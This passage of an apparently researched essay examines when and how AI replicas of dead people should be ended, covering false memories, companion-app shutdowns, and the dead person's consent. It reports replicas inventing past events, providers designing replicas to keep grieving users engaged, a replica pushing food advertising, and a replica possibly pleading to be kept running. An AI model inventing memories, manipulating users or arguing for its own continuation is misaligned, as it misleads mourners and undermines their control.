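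This is a reasonable answer to Lindemann's worry about an external bond. Mourners have always used graves, letters and photographs to keep a bond going, and nobody thinks this confines the bond to those objects. The claim about incompleteness is less convincing. It dates from 2022, and a replica that has a copied voice and remembers last night's conversation is less obviously incomplete than the replicas the claim was about. The evidence from the Fudan interviews is mixed. Mistakes reminded some users that they were talking to software, but the man with the forgetful uncle made the mistakes part of the story.

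Krueger and Osler raise what may be the most serious objection to their own view. A company that earns more when people talk to its replicas more has "an incentive to sustain grief", and could design the replicas to make stopping hard. A user can choose how she approaches the game of make-believe, but the provider decides whether the replica asks her to stay when she says goodnight.

They do not say how long anyone should use a replica. They expect some people to replace it soon with other practices and others to value it for years, so they don't treat long use as a sign that something has gone wrong.

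### Memories that nobody had

Even if make-believe keeps a user from thinking that her grandmother is really there, she can still believe what the replica tells her about the past. The woman who called her replica a crutch showed it an old photograph. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that she had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't remember this, and she could no longer ask her grandmother whether it had happened. She asked herself whether she had forgotten, "or did the agent invent it?"

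Helena Ward, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion" in a paper published on 3 November 2026. As SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) explains, she means that false material from a replica enters a mourner's memory and begins to shape their idea of the dead person. This happens because a generative replica says everything in the same voice, whether it is echoing something the dead person wrote, extrapolating from their opinions, or inventing something entirely. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well, in which some passages are made up but unmarked, and the parts you recognise lead you to trust the rest.

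In her view, users who want only a feeling of closeness run the same risk. A son who asks his father's replica about the news comes away with a belief about what his father would have thought, which he would not get from looking at a photograph.

The mechanism has some experimental support. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), a report for the psychology site PsyPost, describes an American experiment in which a chatbot slipped small errors into its conversations with people. They formed more false memories and kept fewer correct ones. The experiment did not involve replicas, and the errors were deliberate, so it can't show how often a replica misleads a mourner.

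Ward accepts the objection that memory is unreliable anyway, since siblings embellish the stories they tell each other and mourners forget the bad days. Ward claims only that replicas add a distinctive risk, because the user did not make up the false detail herself and has no easy way to check it. Some of the distortion in the Fudan study came from the users. The woman with the scarf had deliberately kept embarrassing family matters out of what she told the replica. Another participant said she would gradually forget how stern her father had been, because she didn't want him to become like that, though she might have done the same with a photograph album.

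It is therefore unclear how much distortion a replica adds. The user also noticed the scarf case, and interviews are bad at finding false memories that people have accepted as true. Another participant felt that talking to the replica of her grandmother had deepened her vague memories. She may well have been right, but nobody checked whether the memories had also changed.

Ward thinks the risk depends on design. HereAfter's recordings, for example, could not have invented the scarf.

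This matters to Anthony, whose fear of forgetting keeps him from cancelling the replica of his cousin. If Ward is right, going over his memories with a generative replica may also be altering them. His cousin's real messages would be a safer way to preserve those memories. Cancelling the replica would prevent new inventions, but the old ones would remain in his memory, and if he deleted the transcripts he would lose the best way to trace them.

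### Deciding when to end a replica

The user studies don't show whether a particular person would be better off without her replica. Li and Lan recruited participants where people were already discussing digital mourning, and accepted only those who had used a replica for at least a month, so they were unlikely to include anyone who had quickly rejected one. They acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually comfortable with new technology, which could explain some of the enthusiasm. Neither they nor Manning and colleagues followed people over time or compared them with mourners who had no replica.

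The missing comparison is a serious problem. If a survey found that replica users were lonelier than other mourners, the replicas might have isolated them, or lonely people might be more likely to make replicas. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to recruit people soon after a death, measure their grief and social lives before any of them used a replica, and follow users and non-users for a year or more.

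Until somebody does this, there is no good basis for a fixed limit on how long a person may use a replica. The Fudan study did not compare the nine participants who had used one for at least a year with the newer users, so it is unknown which group was doing better.

Frequent use is a poor reason for retiring a replica, although it is the sign a provider can see most easily. It would be more worrying if a user turned down invitations she would once have accepted, or avoided reminders that the person had died. It would be more worrying still if she wanted to stop and couldn't, because then she herself would think something was wrong. Her continued subscription wouldn't show that she wanted to keep using the replica, since a person who is afraid to quit will go on paying.

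These signs are reasons to end a replica, but also to expect that ending it suddenly would hurt the user. A user who has stopped seeing her friends has fewer people to turn to when the replica is gone. It makes sense for her to rebuild other support first and to try short periods without the replica, which would also show how much she depends on it. There is much less reason to intervene when a user still sees her friends and can talk about the death, since the idea that she would grieve better without the replica is so far only a hypothesis.

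The Colorado study did include some planned endings. Every volunteer knew the conversations would be short. A facilitator was available throughout, and an interview followed. The woman whose grandmother had promised to visit told the replica, "I'd like for you to come to me again." Manning and colleagues offered volunteers information about counselling, but the study ended with the interview, so they did not record how she felt a week later.

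## What happens to people when an AI they are attached to is ended?

Researchers know far more about losing an AI companion than about losing a replica, because companion services have closed or changed while large online communities watched. Neither of the two fullest studies of replica users followed anyone through the loss of a replica. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos write about how replica users respond to loss, but they drew on press reports about actual users and interviews with potential ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues count Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's ideas for retiring replicas as part of a design literature they call largely speculative.

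### Soulmate, Replika and Moxie

The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023 after the company that owned it changed hands. Its few thousand active users had about a week's notice, according to Al-Sibai in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. In *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks, who studies communication between people and machines at Syracuse University, analysed what 58 users wrote in the days before and after the shutdown. Most of them described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death. A few were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University, while others were deeply distraught. They knew that the companion was not a person, but Banks summed up their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

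Most coped by saving the companion's persona and recreating it on another platform. When Mike Hepp heard that Soulmate was closing, he questioned his companion, Sam, and used the answers to make an imitation on the app Kindroid. He gave the new Sam a backstory in which a hurricane had destroyed Soulmate's Florida offices, and he felt that they had picked up where they left off. A user who goes by Hilary Coyote asked her companion, Allur, whether she should do the same, and it said no. The day before the app closed, she held a mourning ritual she had devised herself.

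Banks recruited people through the forum where they were discussing Soulmate's closure, so the study shows how the loss felt to users who were attached enough to write about it. It can't show what share of all users grieved.

Replika's users lost only part of a companion. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 posts on Replika forums from the weeks before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share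 of negative posts did not rise in the same way in February 2022, or after a later, less contentious update.

Posts with phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" rose fivefold, from 0.13% of the total to 0.65%. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 did express sadness, and 40 attributed it to losing the companion altogether, even though it was still answering.

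De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same one. To test this, they asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. People who imagined that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for people who imagined no change. In a further experiment, where the imagined update made the companion more capable, better language skills raised mourning only from 14 to 21. Mourning reached 40 when the new abilities let the companion talk to thousands of other users and fall in love with hundreds of them. Participants were predicting their reactions, but their answers fit what Replika users wrote about a real update.

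A provider that moves a replica to a newer and better model could therefore upset its users without removing anything. OpenAI made such a switch in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the old model. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events" involving real mourning* describes an analysis of 1,482 protest posts, in which users grieved for the model much as people grieve for a dead friend. OpenAI later made GPT-4o available again. People had also used ChatGPT to make replicas of the dead, and the switch would have affected those users too.

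Moxie was a companion robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Its maker, Embodied, shut down after a funding round collapsed. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), Bengisu Cagiltay and colleagues found in *RIP Moxie* (2026) that the robot's abrupt end placed a heavy emotional and technical burden on families. Embodied released OpenMoxie, which let owners try to keep the robot's basic functions running, but this kind of rescue shifts the upkeep from the company to the parents. Parents also have to explain the loss to a child, as Jason Gowin would if You, Only Virtual closed.

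### Thirty disruptions compared

These cases differ in too many ways to show which features of an ending cause harm. Do and colleagues tried to identify those features by comparing 30 events, on 19 platforms, in which a company altered or ended companions that people were already using between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them the companion became unavailable, usually because the whole service closed. In the others, companies changed the underlying model, capped the number of messages, narrowed what users could talk about, or removed a feature or a way of reaching the companion. Fifteen of the events happened for safety or regulatory reasons, 11 for financial or strategic reasons, and five because of ordinary product development, with one event counted twice. One platform, Janitor AI, lost its access to a model because of an upstream supplier's terms, much as Project December had.

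Two researchers rated each event high or low on four risk factors, using only facts available by the time the change took effect. Relational discontinuity is high if the change removes or sharply restricts something the relationship relied on. Population vulnerability is high if the change directly affects children or people with health problems. Communication deficit is high if the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand. Transition-support deficit is high if the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, a refund or a farewell. Soulmate's closure rated low for communication deficit, because users had a week's notice, and high for transition-support deficit, because they had no practical help.

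The researchers could identify a clear date and a busy enough Reddit forum for 19 of the events. They collected all 7,096,739 posts and comments made from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They then used software to classify each one by whether its language resembled that of forums about depression, anxiety, stress, suicide or loneliness. They also used a separate word list, taken from forums for the bereaved, to measure how agitated and how positive the language of grief was.

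The study uses an interrupted time series. The 90 days before the change show how common anxious language was on a forum and whether it was already increasing. The model projects this trend past the date of the change and looks for a sudden jump on the day and a different slope afterwards. It also accounts for three forums that the change did not affect, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If anxious language rose on all the forums in the same week, the cause was probably something in the news.

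After an event of average risk, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5%. If 2 in every 100 posts contained such language beforehand, this rise would take the number to about 2.2 in 100. The odds rose by 10.1% for anxious language and 5.8% for stressed language, and grief-related language became more agitated by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Stress then eased by about 0.4% a day.

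The risk factors made a larger difference. Each percentage in the table is the difference in odds between events the researchers rated high on a factor and those they rated low.

| Risk factor | Events rated high, of 30 | Gap at once | Gap in the daily trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | 22 | Suicidal language +45.6%, loneliness +35.2%, stress +12.3%, depression +9.7% | Anxiety −2.5%, depression −1.4%, stress −0.9% |
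| Transition-support deficit | 22 | Loneliness +49.2%, depression +7.7% | Loneliness −3.8%, depression −1.2% |
| Communication deficit | 20 | None found | Depression +1.4% |
| Population vulnerability | 9 | None found | None found |

Reactions were sharp but faded faster when people lost something central to the relationship, and also when they got no practical help. With only 19 events, the estimates are imprecise. The 45.6% gap in suicidal language could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 91%, and the 49.2% gap in loneliness anywhere from 7% to 108%. The plausible range for the average rise in suicidal language includes zero.

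Where relational discontinuity was high, the language of grief was more agitated but also more positive, which seems odd. Do and colleagues don't explain this, but a finding by De Freitas and colleagues might explain it. They found that "joyful" posts also increased after Replika's update, and many were ironic jokes, declarations of loyalty and fond memories of the companion as it used to be.

The study measures changes in a community's writing and does not diagnose individuals. Posts on a forum may become darker because regular members feel worse or because different people start posting. The second explanation is a real possibility, since the number of posts a day on Replika's forums quadrupled after the 2023 update. The software may also misclassify posts as suicidal, because Soulmate's users called the shutdown a death and may have used some of the same words that appear in suicidal writing.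 Do and colleagues acknowledge that their list of disruptions probably favours controversial events, because they generally included a change only if it cut off access altogether or users had complained about it. They also acknowledge that other events on a platform at the same time could have contributed to the results.

The finding about practical help needs particular caution, because a company that lets users export their conversations may also have treated them well in other ways. The export itself may not explain why they sounded less lonely. The finding is still some evidence that how a company ends a service matters, as well as the fact that it ends.

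### Whether the loss seems final, and who chose it

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts on five forums of the same kind. They used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to be about endings from a total of 307,717, then analysed about 800 by hand. They found that many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. After a safety update, these users would say that the companion was trapped behind the new restrictions. They believed it was still intact, so they could hope to rescue it.

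Users who thought a loss was reversible tended to keep trying to reverse it, by rewriting prompts, asking for advice and moving old conversations to other apps. One user fed archives of conversations, letters and memories into new systems, knowing that the companion "will glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to the cycle. People who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that an ending should be unmistakable.

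De Freitas and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their experiment, people who imagined a companion turning cold expected to mourn less if the company let them go back to the old version, rating their mourning at 39 out of 100 instead of 51. But these participants were offered a way back that worked, while the users who got stuck could only hope for one and felt another loss each time an attempt failed. Among people whose imagined companion hadn't changed, the offer to go back raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a change.

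Poonsiriwong and colleagues also report that users who ended the relationship themselves coped better. These users asked for less help, made fewer attempts at repair and wrote more as if the matter were closed. One set firm rules, including no last message and no replacement character, and said it was important not to stay alone with the experience. Another said the companion had given her the confidence to come out as transgender, and left because she wanted to live that life outside "a digital space".

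However, the researchers' own table of seven common patterns does not support this. Two of the patterns are endings that the user chose, one with strong attachment and one with weak. For both, the table lists the usual response as trying to fix the loss or getting stuck in a loop, the same as for changes imposed by a platform. It lists moving on for only one pattern, in which the companion itself seemed to end the relationship. It also lists getting stuck in a loop for a loss that users saw as permanent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that finality helps people accept a loss.

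The table's entries on finality are also less informative than they look. It describes both kinds of chosen ending as "ambiguous", but the researchers explain that this label partly reflects their own difficulty in judging finality, since people looking back on an ending seldom say whether they think it could be undone. The table's entries on how users responded contradict the text, which is harder to explain.

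Even without this conflict, the evidence about chosen endings would be weak. Poonsiriwong and colleagues saw fewer of them than of other endings. Users who delete an app and never think of it again have no reason to write about it on a forum, nor do those who secretly reinstall it the next day. People may also choose to leave because they are already getting better. The claim that choosing an ending brings closure is plausible, and it matches Anthony's feeling that he is outgrowing the replica of his cousin, but nobody has properly tested it.

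### Advance warning

Li Linlin, 24, exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. She cried for days after large Chinese technology companies closed their companion services to comply with new government restrictions, as Fu (2026) reports in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*. Some of those affected spoke of an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Coyote also cried all night when she heard about Soulmate, but she had a week to set up a support group on Zoom and plan her ritual.

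The comparison suggests that warning helps people, but the two women also differ in other ways. An experiment can better isolate the effect of warning because participants are randomly chosen to receive it. Gahui Kim and colleagues ran one for *No Time to Say Goodbye* (2026), in which they ended people's interactions with an immersive AI system either suddenly or after warning them. Do and colleagues report that the people who were warned felt less loss, and that warning helped most where attachment was strong. This is the best evidence that warning itself makes a difference, though losing a system in an experiment is very different from losing a companion of two years.

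Do and colleagues' results seem to contradict the idea that warning helps, since they detected no effect from a lack of communication on the day of a change. Their model may have missed the effect because it uses a single date for each event. If a company announces a closure a week ahead, some of the distress will come with the announcement. The model treats the days before the closure as normal, so that distress can be counted as part of the forum's usual mood. The forums where companies had explained little did become relatively more depressed over the following fortnight, which is at least consistent with warning being useful. Rating communication simply as high or low also hides differences between cases. Moxie counts as a case of adequate notice, yet Cagiltay and colleagues describe its end as abrupt.

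Warning users before a shutdown probably makes some of their grief come earlier rather than removing it. They then have time to save the conversations, ask a last question or arrange not to be alone on the evening it happens.

### How far this applies to replicas

Losing the replica of her father could make a daughter relive the days after his death, particularly if she is still in the worst of her grief. An unannounced shutdown would also repeat the shock of a sudden death. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that people usually lose each other after an illness, a growing distance or a gradual loss of contact, or with some chance of meeting again, and that a company's shutdown of an AI companion or robot involves none of these.

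This argument overstates the contrast. Soulmate's users had a week's warning, Replika restored the old behaviour to established users after seven weeks, and Roman Mazurenko's friends had no warning of his death. But it does apply to someone whose father died after a long illness. She had months to prepare for losing him and might have no time to prepare for losing the replica.

The earlier death could also make the second loss easier to bear. When Soulmate closed, all that remained of users' companions was what they had saved. When a replica of a dead father closes, the facts of his life are unchanged, and his daughter already knows how to live without him, or has begun to learn. Joshua Barbeau, who made Jessica Pereira's replica eight years after her death, was able to stop using it before its credits ran out.

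Because the replica stands for a real person, other people can share the loss. Mike told Banks that when Soulmate took away his companion, Anne, he felt he was losing the love of his life, but he had no one to talk to who had grown up with her. The daughter has a mother and a brother with their own memories of her father. They can help her if she misses him, but they may not be much help if she misses having someone to tell about her day at eleven at night. In that case, she is in nearly the same position as someone who has lost a companion.

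She may also get less sympathy for the second loss than for the first. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* points out that mourners normally benefit when others share their understanding that the loss is real and that they deserve support. Friends who brought food after the funeral might be baffled to hear, two years later, that she is grieving for an app. Barbeau had not told Pereira's family about the replica, so he would have had to admit that it existed before asking them to comfort him over its end. Soulmate's users at least had each other, because they all lost their companions at once. Someone who has made a private replica on a general companion app may not know anybody else with one.

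A change in manner could be worse with a replica than with a companion. Replika's users felt rejected when their companions began to change the subject. If a new model made the replica of a dead father curt, his daughter might know that a supplier had updated the software and still feel that her father had turned cold towards her. The new behaviour could also affect how she remembers him. But she could use her memories to dismiss the behaviour as nothing like him, which a companion's user could not do because the companion has no past outside the platform.

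The benefits of choosing the ending are less likely to carry over. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note that relationships with AI companions have no natural end point, so the user has to end them, and that some Replika users felt guilty about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it. They hypothesize that this guilt could keep people tied to a companion, but leave that for others to test. A widow who cancels a replica of her husband has more to feel guilty about, because she may feel that she is sending him away or deliberately doing what his illness did. If the replica were shut down without her having a say, she would at least not have to make that decision.

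The users also differ, in that many people in the companion studies were in love. Between a third and a half of the Replika users surveyed by De Freitas and colleagues regarded the companion as a partner, and they felt closer to it than to their closest friend. The replica users whom researchers have interviewed were seldom mourning a partner, so the companion studies may overstate how strongly most of them would feel the end of a replica. The studies could just as easily understate it for a parent who has lost a child, and none of Do and colleagues' percentages can serve as an estimate for either group.

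The clearest practical difference between losing a replica and losing a companion chatbot is that the material a replica was built from may survive, while a companion's user can at most keep a record of the chatbot's output. This should make the end of a replica much easier to bear for someone who wants to remember her father.

It also means the daughter can always try to make another replica. Most Soulmate users coped by recreating their companions elsewhere, and Hepp was happy with the result. But the user who kept feeding archives into new systems was doing the same thing and couldn't stop. The daughter would have better material to work with than either Hepp or that user.

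## What is owed to the dead person, and does their consent settle the ending?

Each time the daughter rebuilds her father's replica, she uses his words, and he may never have agreed to that. He might have his own claim against keeping the replica running, or against deleting it. Either claim depends on whether people can wrong the dead.

### The informational corpse

In *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information*, Öhman and Floridi argue that a person's memories, messages and search history partly make that person who they are. In their view, personal data is therefore ours in the way our body is, rather than the way our car is. They call what remains of it after a death an "informational corpse" and argue that the living should treat it with dignity even though it can't feel anything.

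People who think we owe something to the dead themselves find their best evidence in how museums treat very old bodies. Ötzi the Iceman has no known family to upset, but most people would think it wrong for a museum to put a Santa hat on him to attract visitors at Christmas. *Digital remains should be treated like physical ones* (Floridi and Öhman, 2018) recommends the International Council of Museums' code of ethics as a model for companies that hold data about the dead. Under such a code, a company could not use that data solely for profit.

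They worry most about alteration, because a company will probably earn more from an enjoyable version of the dead person than from an accurate one. One of their examples is Eter9, a social network whose software agents keep posting after a user dies. The agents seek out contact with other users, so an unsociable man leaves behind a sociable imitation. A company that tuned a replica of the daughter's father to keep her chatting would wrong him in the same way, even if she preferred the altered version.

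On this view, a dead person has a stronger complaint against keeping a replica running than against ending it. Respect for a corpse seldom requires keeping it in use, and Öhman and Floridi point out that archaeologists rebury bodies after examining them.

The philosopher Patrick Stokes is more worried about deletion. In Deakin University's *Online artefacts of the dead should not be deleted* (2023), he argues that the dead have a right to be remembered and that preservation should be the default, though there may be good reasons to delete some accounts. The Ethics Centre's *Online grief and the digital dead* supports this with Jeffrey Blustein's view that memory can "rescue the dead from insignificance". On this account, people die a second time when nobody remembers them any more, and deleting what they left behind brings that closer.

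These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Stokes is discussing social media accounts, which hold the dead person's own words. The father's texts and voicemails are the equivalent here. If his daughter keeps them, she can delete everything the replica generated without making him easier to forget.

### The objection that only the living have interests

The legal scholar Edina Harbinja defends a right to post-mortem privacy, which she defines as people's right to control what becomes of their reputation, dignity, integrity, secrets and memory after death (quoted in Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024, *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*). Unlike the respect owed to a corpse, this right depends on what the person wanted. Suppose the father had texted his daughter about a gambling debt and hidden it from his wife. If the replica mentions the debt to his widow, it infringes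 his privacy by telling her the truth. Ending the replica would not fully protect the secret, because the texts would still be in the archive.

The obvious objection to both views is that the father no longer exists, so he cannot be wronged. The law is mostly consistent with this objection. Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe (2026) explain in *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* that an injury to the dead often has no legal recognition unless a court can restate it as an injury to someone living.

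A Spectator review of Öhman's later book repeats the common reply that disparaging people after they are dead must wrong them, because disparaging them behind their backs while they are alive wrongs them even if they never hear of it. The comparison is weak because only a living victim can lose friends or a job without learning why.

A promise is a better example. If the daughter promised her dying father, at his request, that she would never make a replica of him, and then made one the week after the funeral, she would have broken her word to him. It would be strange to say that the promise lapsed when he died, since that is when it was supposed to take effect.

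Even someone who rejects this has a reason to respect the wishes of the dead, since people care during their lives about what will happen afterwards, and wills would reassure nobody if heirs ignored them whenever that was convenient. But this reason gives the dead weaker protection, because it does little for a donor who never expressed a wish or whose wish nobody else knew about. Suppose a man with no family left no instructions, and his only friend made a crude comic replica of him. Öhman and Floridi would still object. A sceptic could answer that the friend, like the museum with the Santa hat, shows a nasty attitude without injuring anyone. The sceptic is hard to refute in this case, so the claims of the dead are most secure where they said what they wanted.

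### What is destroyed when a replica is deleted

In *Bytes the Dust*, Barnhart, Comerci and Braun (2025) define decommissioning a digital copy of a dead person as withdrawing it, dismantling it or leaving it unable to do what it was made for. They think the right way to do this may depend on whether the copy is a proxy or an extension of the person. A proxy imitates someone's style and decisions without being them, and what it leaves behind is like an artefact they owned. An extension carries on their values, projects and relationships, so its remains are more like an informational corpse. A family could dispose of a proxy's remains as it would a desk, but an extension's remains seem to call for something like a funeral.

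There may be no fact about which of these a replica is. Kozlovski and colleagues note that some theories of identity allow a person to continue by degrees, just as a heap of sand can lose grains with no exact point at which it stops being a heap. They add that it is unclear who, if anyone, has the authority to decide. Barnhart and colleagues expect people to disagree even about their own replicas.

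A different argument by Kozlovski and colleagues is more useful to a family. They start from the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that people often face several options and could reasonably choose any of them. Suppose the daughter asks the replica whether to take a job in another city. Her father admired ambition and also liked having his children nearby, so either answer would be in character. If he were alive, he would decide, and his decision would help shape the kind of father he was. The replica also gives an answer, but software selects it, so it isn't his choice.

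If later replies build on earlier ones, these choices can add up. After three years of encouraging her to take risks, the replica may imitate a bolder man than her father was. Kozlovski and colleagues call this drift and don't claim it is technically unavoidable. A designer could make the replica keep returning to its original profile, but it would imitate a father who never changes, which is also unlike a living person.

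As long as somebody keeps the father's texts and voicemails, deleting the replica destroys very little that was his. It would erase a description the company wrote, a voice model the company computed from his voicemails, his daughter's side of her conversations with the replica, and the choices software made in his name. He didn't say or do any of this, and his share in the replica gets smaller the longer it runs.

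People who built their own replicas are an important exception. A donor like Michael Bommer, who made his with Eternos, may have recorded stories that exist only on the company's servers. Deleting them would be like burning the only copy of a memoir, so someone should export them first.

The replica might also have a claim of its own. Öhman and Floridi call digital remains moral patients, meaning that people can wrong them. They base this status on the data having been part of a human being, so it applies most clearly to what the donor left and much less clearly to sentences a language model has composed since. Their argument does not require the replica to have feelings or want to continue.

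### If the donor refused

In *Governing Ghostbots*, Edwards, Harbinja and McVey (2023) propose that people should be able to put an enforceable "do not bot me" clause in their wills, whether paper or digital. Whether such a clause would be legally binding today is a separate question from whether the family should respect it.

There is good evidence that the public thinks a refusal matters. In August 2023, 222 American adults took part in an online survey experiment about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a virtual android from the texts, recordings and images she left. When participants did not know what Catherine had wanted, 11.3% thought this would be socially acceptable. The researchers then told about half of them, chosen at random, that she had agreed to it while alive, and told the rest that she had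 objected. The plan was acceptable to 58% of the first group and 3% of the second.

Catherine's agreement made a large difference, but participants were judging only whether to make a replica. They were not asked to consider a case in which her mother had already been talking to one every night for a year when Catherine's objection was found in a drawer. Even among those told that Catherine had agreed, 42% did not call the plan acceptable.

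If the daughter discovers after a year that her father had refused to be replicated, the process of retiring the replica should begin right away. He had the right to refuse, and her attachment to the replica does not change what he wanted, but it is a reason to give her time to prepare. Shutting the replica down the same evening could badly hurt her, while keeping it for a few more weeks would add little to a wrong that has already lasted a year.

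She also needs to work out what he refused, because a man who did not want to become a chatbot may have been happy for his children to keep his voicemails. The Spectator's review reports that Öhman's model for looking after the remains of the dead is Max Brod, who published Franz Kafka's manuscripts although Kafka, his friend, had asked him to burn them. Brod disobeyed Kafka to save what Kafka had written, whereas a replica produces things that its donor never wrote. A family could follow Brod's example and keep letters that the father wanted them to destroy, but that example doesn't justify keeping a replica that the father had refused.

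### If the donor said nothing

When mourners make a replica of someone, that person has probably left no instructions about it. Jessica Pereira died eight years before Joshua Barbeau made a replica of her, when hardly anyone would have thought of leaving instructions about chatbots. As Hollanek told the Polish news agency PAP, it is impossible to obtain consent from the dead (Polskie Radio, 2025).

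The survey suggests how silent donors might have answered. When participants imagined being Catherine, 59% opposed their own recreation and 28% would have agreed to it. Öhman and Floridi cite a 2014 survey in which a majority of internet users preferred to have their data destroyed after they died. Younger people may be more willing to be recreated. TechRadar's *Our mind isn't a dataset* reports a survey of 3,000 people in which a third of millennials and a quarter of Generation Z wanted to preserve themselves with AI, compared with 10% of Generation X. That survey came from a company, EduBrain, and is weaker evidence, but even in it most millennials did not want to be preserved this way.

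The living therefore shouldn't treat silence as permission. Relatives can't easily supply the missing consent either, since only 27% of participants found the plan for Catherine acceptable when her parents agreed to it. Still, an average is a poor guide to what one man would have thought, and his daughter may have good reason to think he would have found the idea funny. Öhman and Floridi proposed banning companies from recreating people's relatives and friends without the dead person's consent. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think this would be unworkable because consent would be hard for companies to verify. They propose that the company ask whoever supplies the data whether the dead person ever talked about being remembered or left instructions for their belongings.

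If a man left no wishes about his replica and it is already in use, the living have considerable freedom to end it. If his daughter talks to the replica and her brother says their father would have wanted her to continue, the brother has no evidence for this. Asking the replica doesn't help, even if it produces pleas to be kept running, because the software would be making another choice in the father's name.

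A change in how the replica behaves can also turn a harmless use into one the donor would have hated. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska illustrate this with an invented service, MaNana. Bianca uses the free version to make a replica of her grandmother Laura, and at first she is impressed by its accent and typing errors. Then, while she is cooking Laura's carbonara recipe, the replica advises her to order a portion from a delivery company instead. Bianca feels that she has disrespected Laura and wants to say goodbye properly, but the app lets her delete only her own account, not the replica. Laura's consent at the start would not have solved this, because few people who agree to a replica are also agreeing to have it used for advertising.

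### If the donor agreed

Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, set one of the strictest standards for consent. They think a replica should exist only if the donor made an explicit, informed decision during life, and that it should use only the data he provided for the purpose and not evolve beyond the limits he set. But they would let his heirs revise, pause or permanently retire the replica, so even on their view, the donor's consent doesn't require anyone to keep it.

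A simple yes also leaves the extent of the permission unclear. If the father agreed that his daughter could talk to a replica of him, he has not said whether she can ask it to settle her quarrel with her brother. In 2025, the family of Chris Pelkey, a man killed in a road-rage shooting in Arizona, used an AI video of him to address the court at his killer's sentencing. In the video, which his sister scripted, the replica said that he believed in forgiveness. Spitale and Germani object that the experience of dying might have changed Pelkey's outlook, and that no data about him could include it. The same doubt applies to consent, since someone who agrees at 60 and then spends a year dying may change their mind without updating the form.

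People also can't give informed consent to software that doesn't exist yet. Kozlovski and colleagues imagine Anne Clark, who dies in 2040 after contributing journals, recordings and interviews to a replica for her family. The replica starts with text, later gains a synthetic voice and finally becomes a video avatar that looks like her. If Clark had pictured only text conversations when she agreed, her family would be relying on permission she never gave. Each major change is therefore a good time for the family to consider whether to keep using the replica.

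The most serious gap is that a dead donor can't change his mind. A volunteer in a medical study can normally withdraw, which makes it safer to agree. If nobody could withdraw the father's consent for him, it would become permanent once he could no longer withdraw it himself. It is more reasonable to treat his consent as permission that someone he trusted can end. Barnhart and colleagues argue that decommissioning needs its own standards of informed consent, and the best time to meet them is when the donor agrees to the replica.

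### If the donor built the replica and wants it to last

A donor who made the replica himself has left stronger evidence of what he wanted, and he may have wanted it to last for decades. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine a dying man called Henry who secretly builds a replica for his adult children and prepays for twenty years of service. His daughter Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first, then increasingly draining, and she feels guilty about stopping because she knows he wanted her to have them.

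Henry's position has some merit. People routinely leave instructions about their burial or a house held in trust, which bind others after their death, and most families try to follow them. He has also paid the bill, so his children can't complain about the cost.

But Henry paid only for the computing, and he had no right to commit Rebecca to spending her evenings talking to the replica. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska call for mutual consent, under which the donor and the user must both agree and the user can stop at any time. A donor's refusal should usually settle the matter, but a donor's wish to continue should not. The living can honor a refusal by leaving the replica alone, whereas continuing requires them to keep talking to it, perhaps for years and at some burden to themselves.

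Henry also wanted his grandchildren to get to know him, which is a better reason for keeping something. They may be too young to have an opinion, and deleting the replica now would decide for them. An archive of his own stories would give them most of what he wanted to pass on, without anyone having to talk to a replica. If he wanted them to be able to talk to it one day, he could ask the family to pause the replica until the youngest was grown up and leave money for storage. He couldn't reasonably ask them to store it for ever. Stokes warns, in another article from Deakin University, that by keeping digital remains "we may be signing ourselves up for infinite costs".

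Bommer compared his replica to something in a drawer. This left his wife much freer, because she could use it or ignore it and still be doing what he had asked.

### An instruction the father could have left

Suppose that the daughter's father had thought about this while he was alive, and was willing to let her have a replica. He might have written something like this:

1. *My daughter may have a replica of me made from the texts and voicemails I sent her. Nobody may use my emails or anything I sent to other people.* This protects his secrets and those of the people he wrote to. It also means that his widow need not hand over her own messages to improve the likeness.

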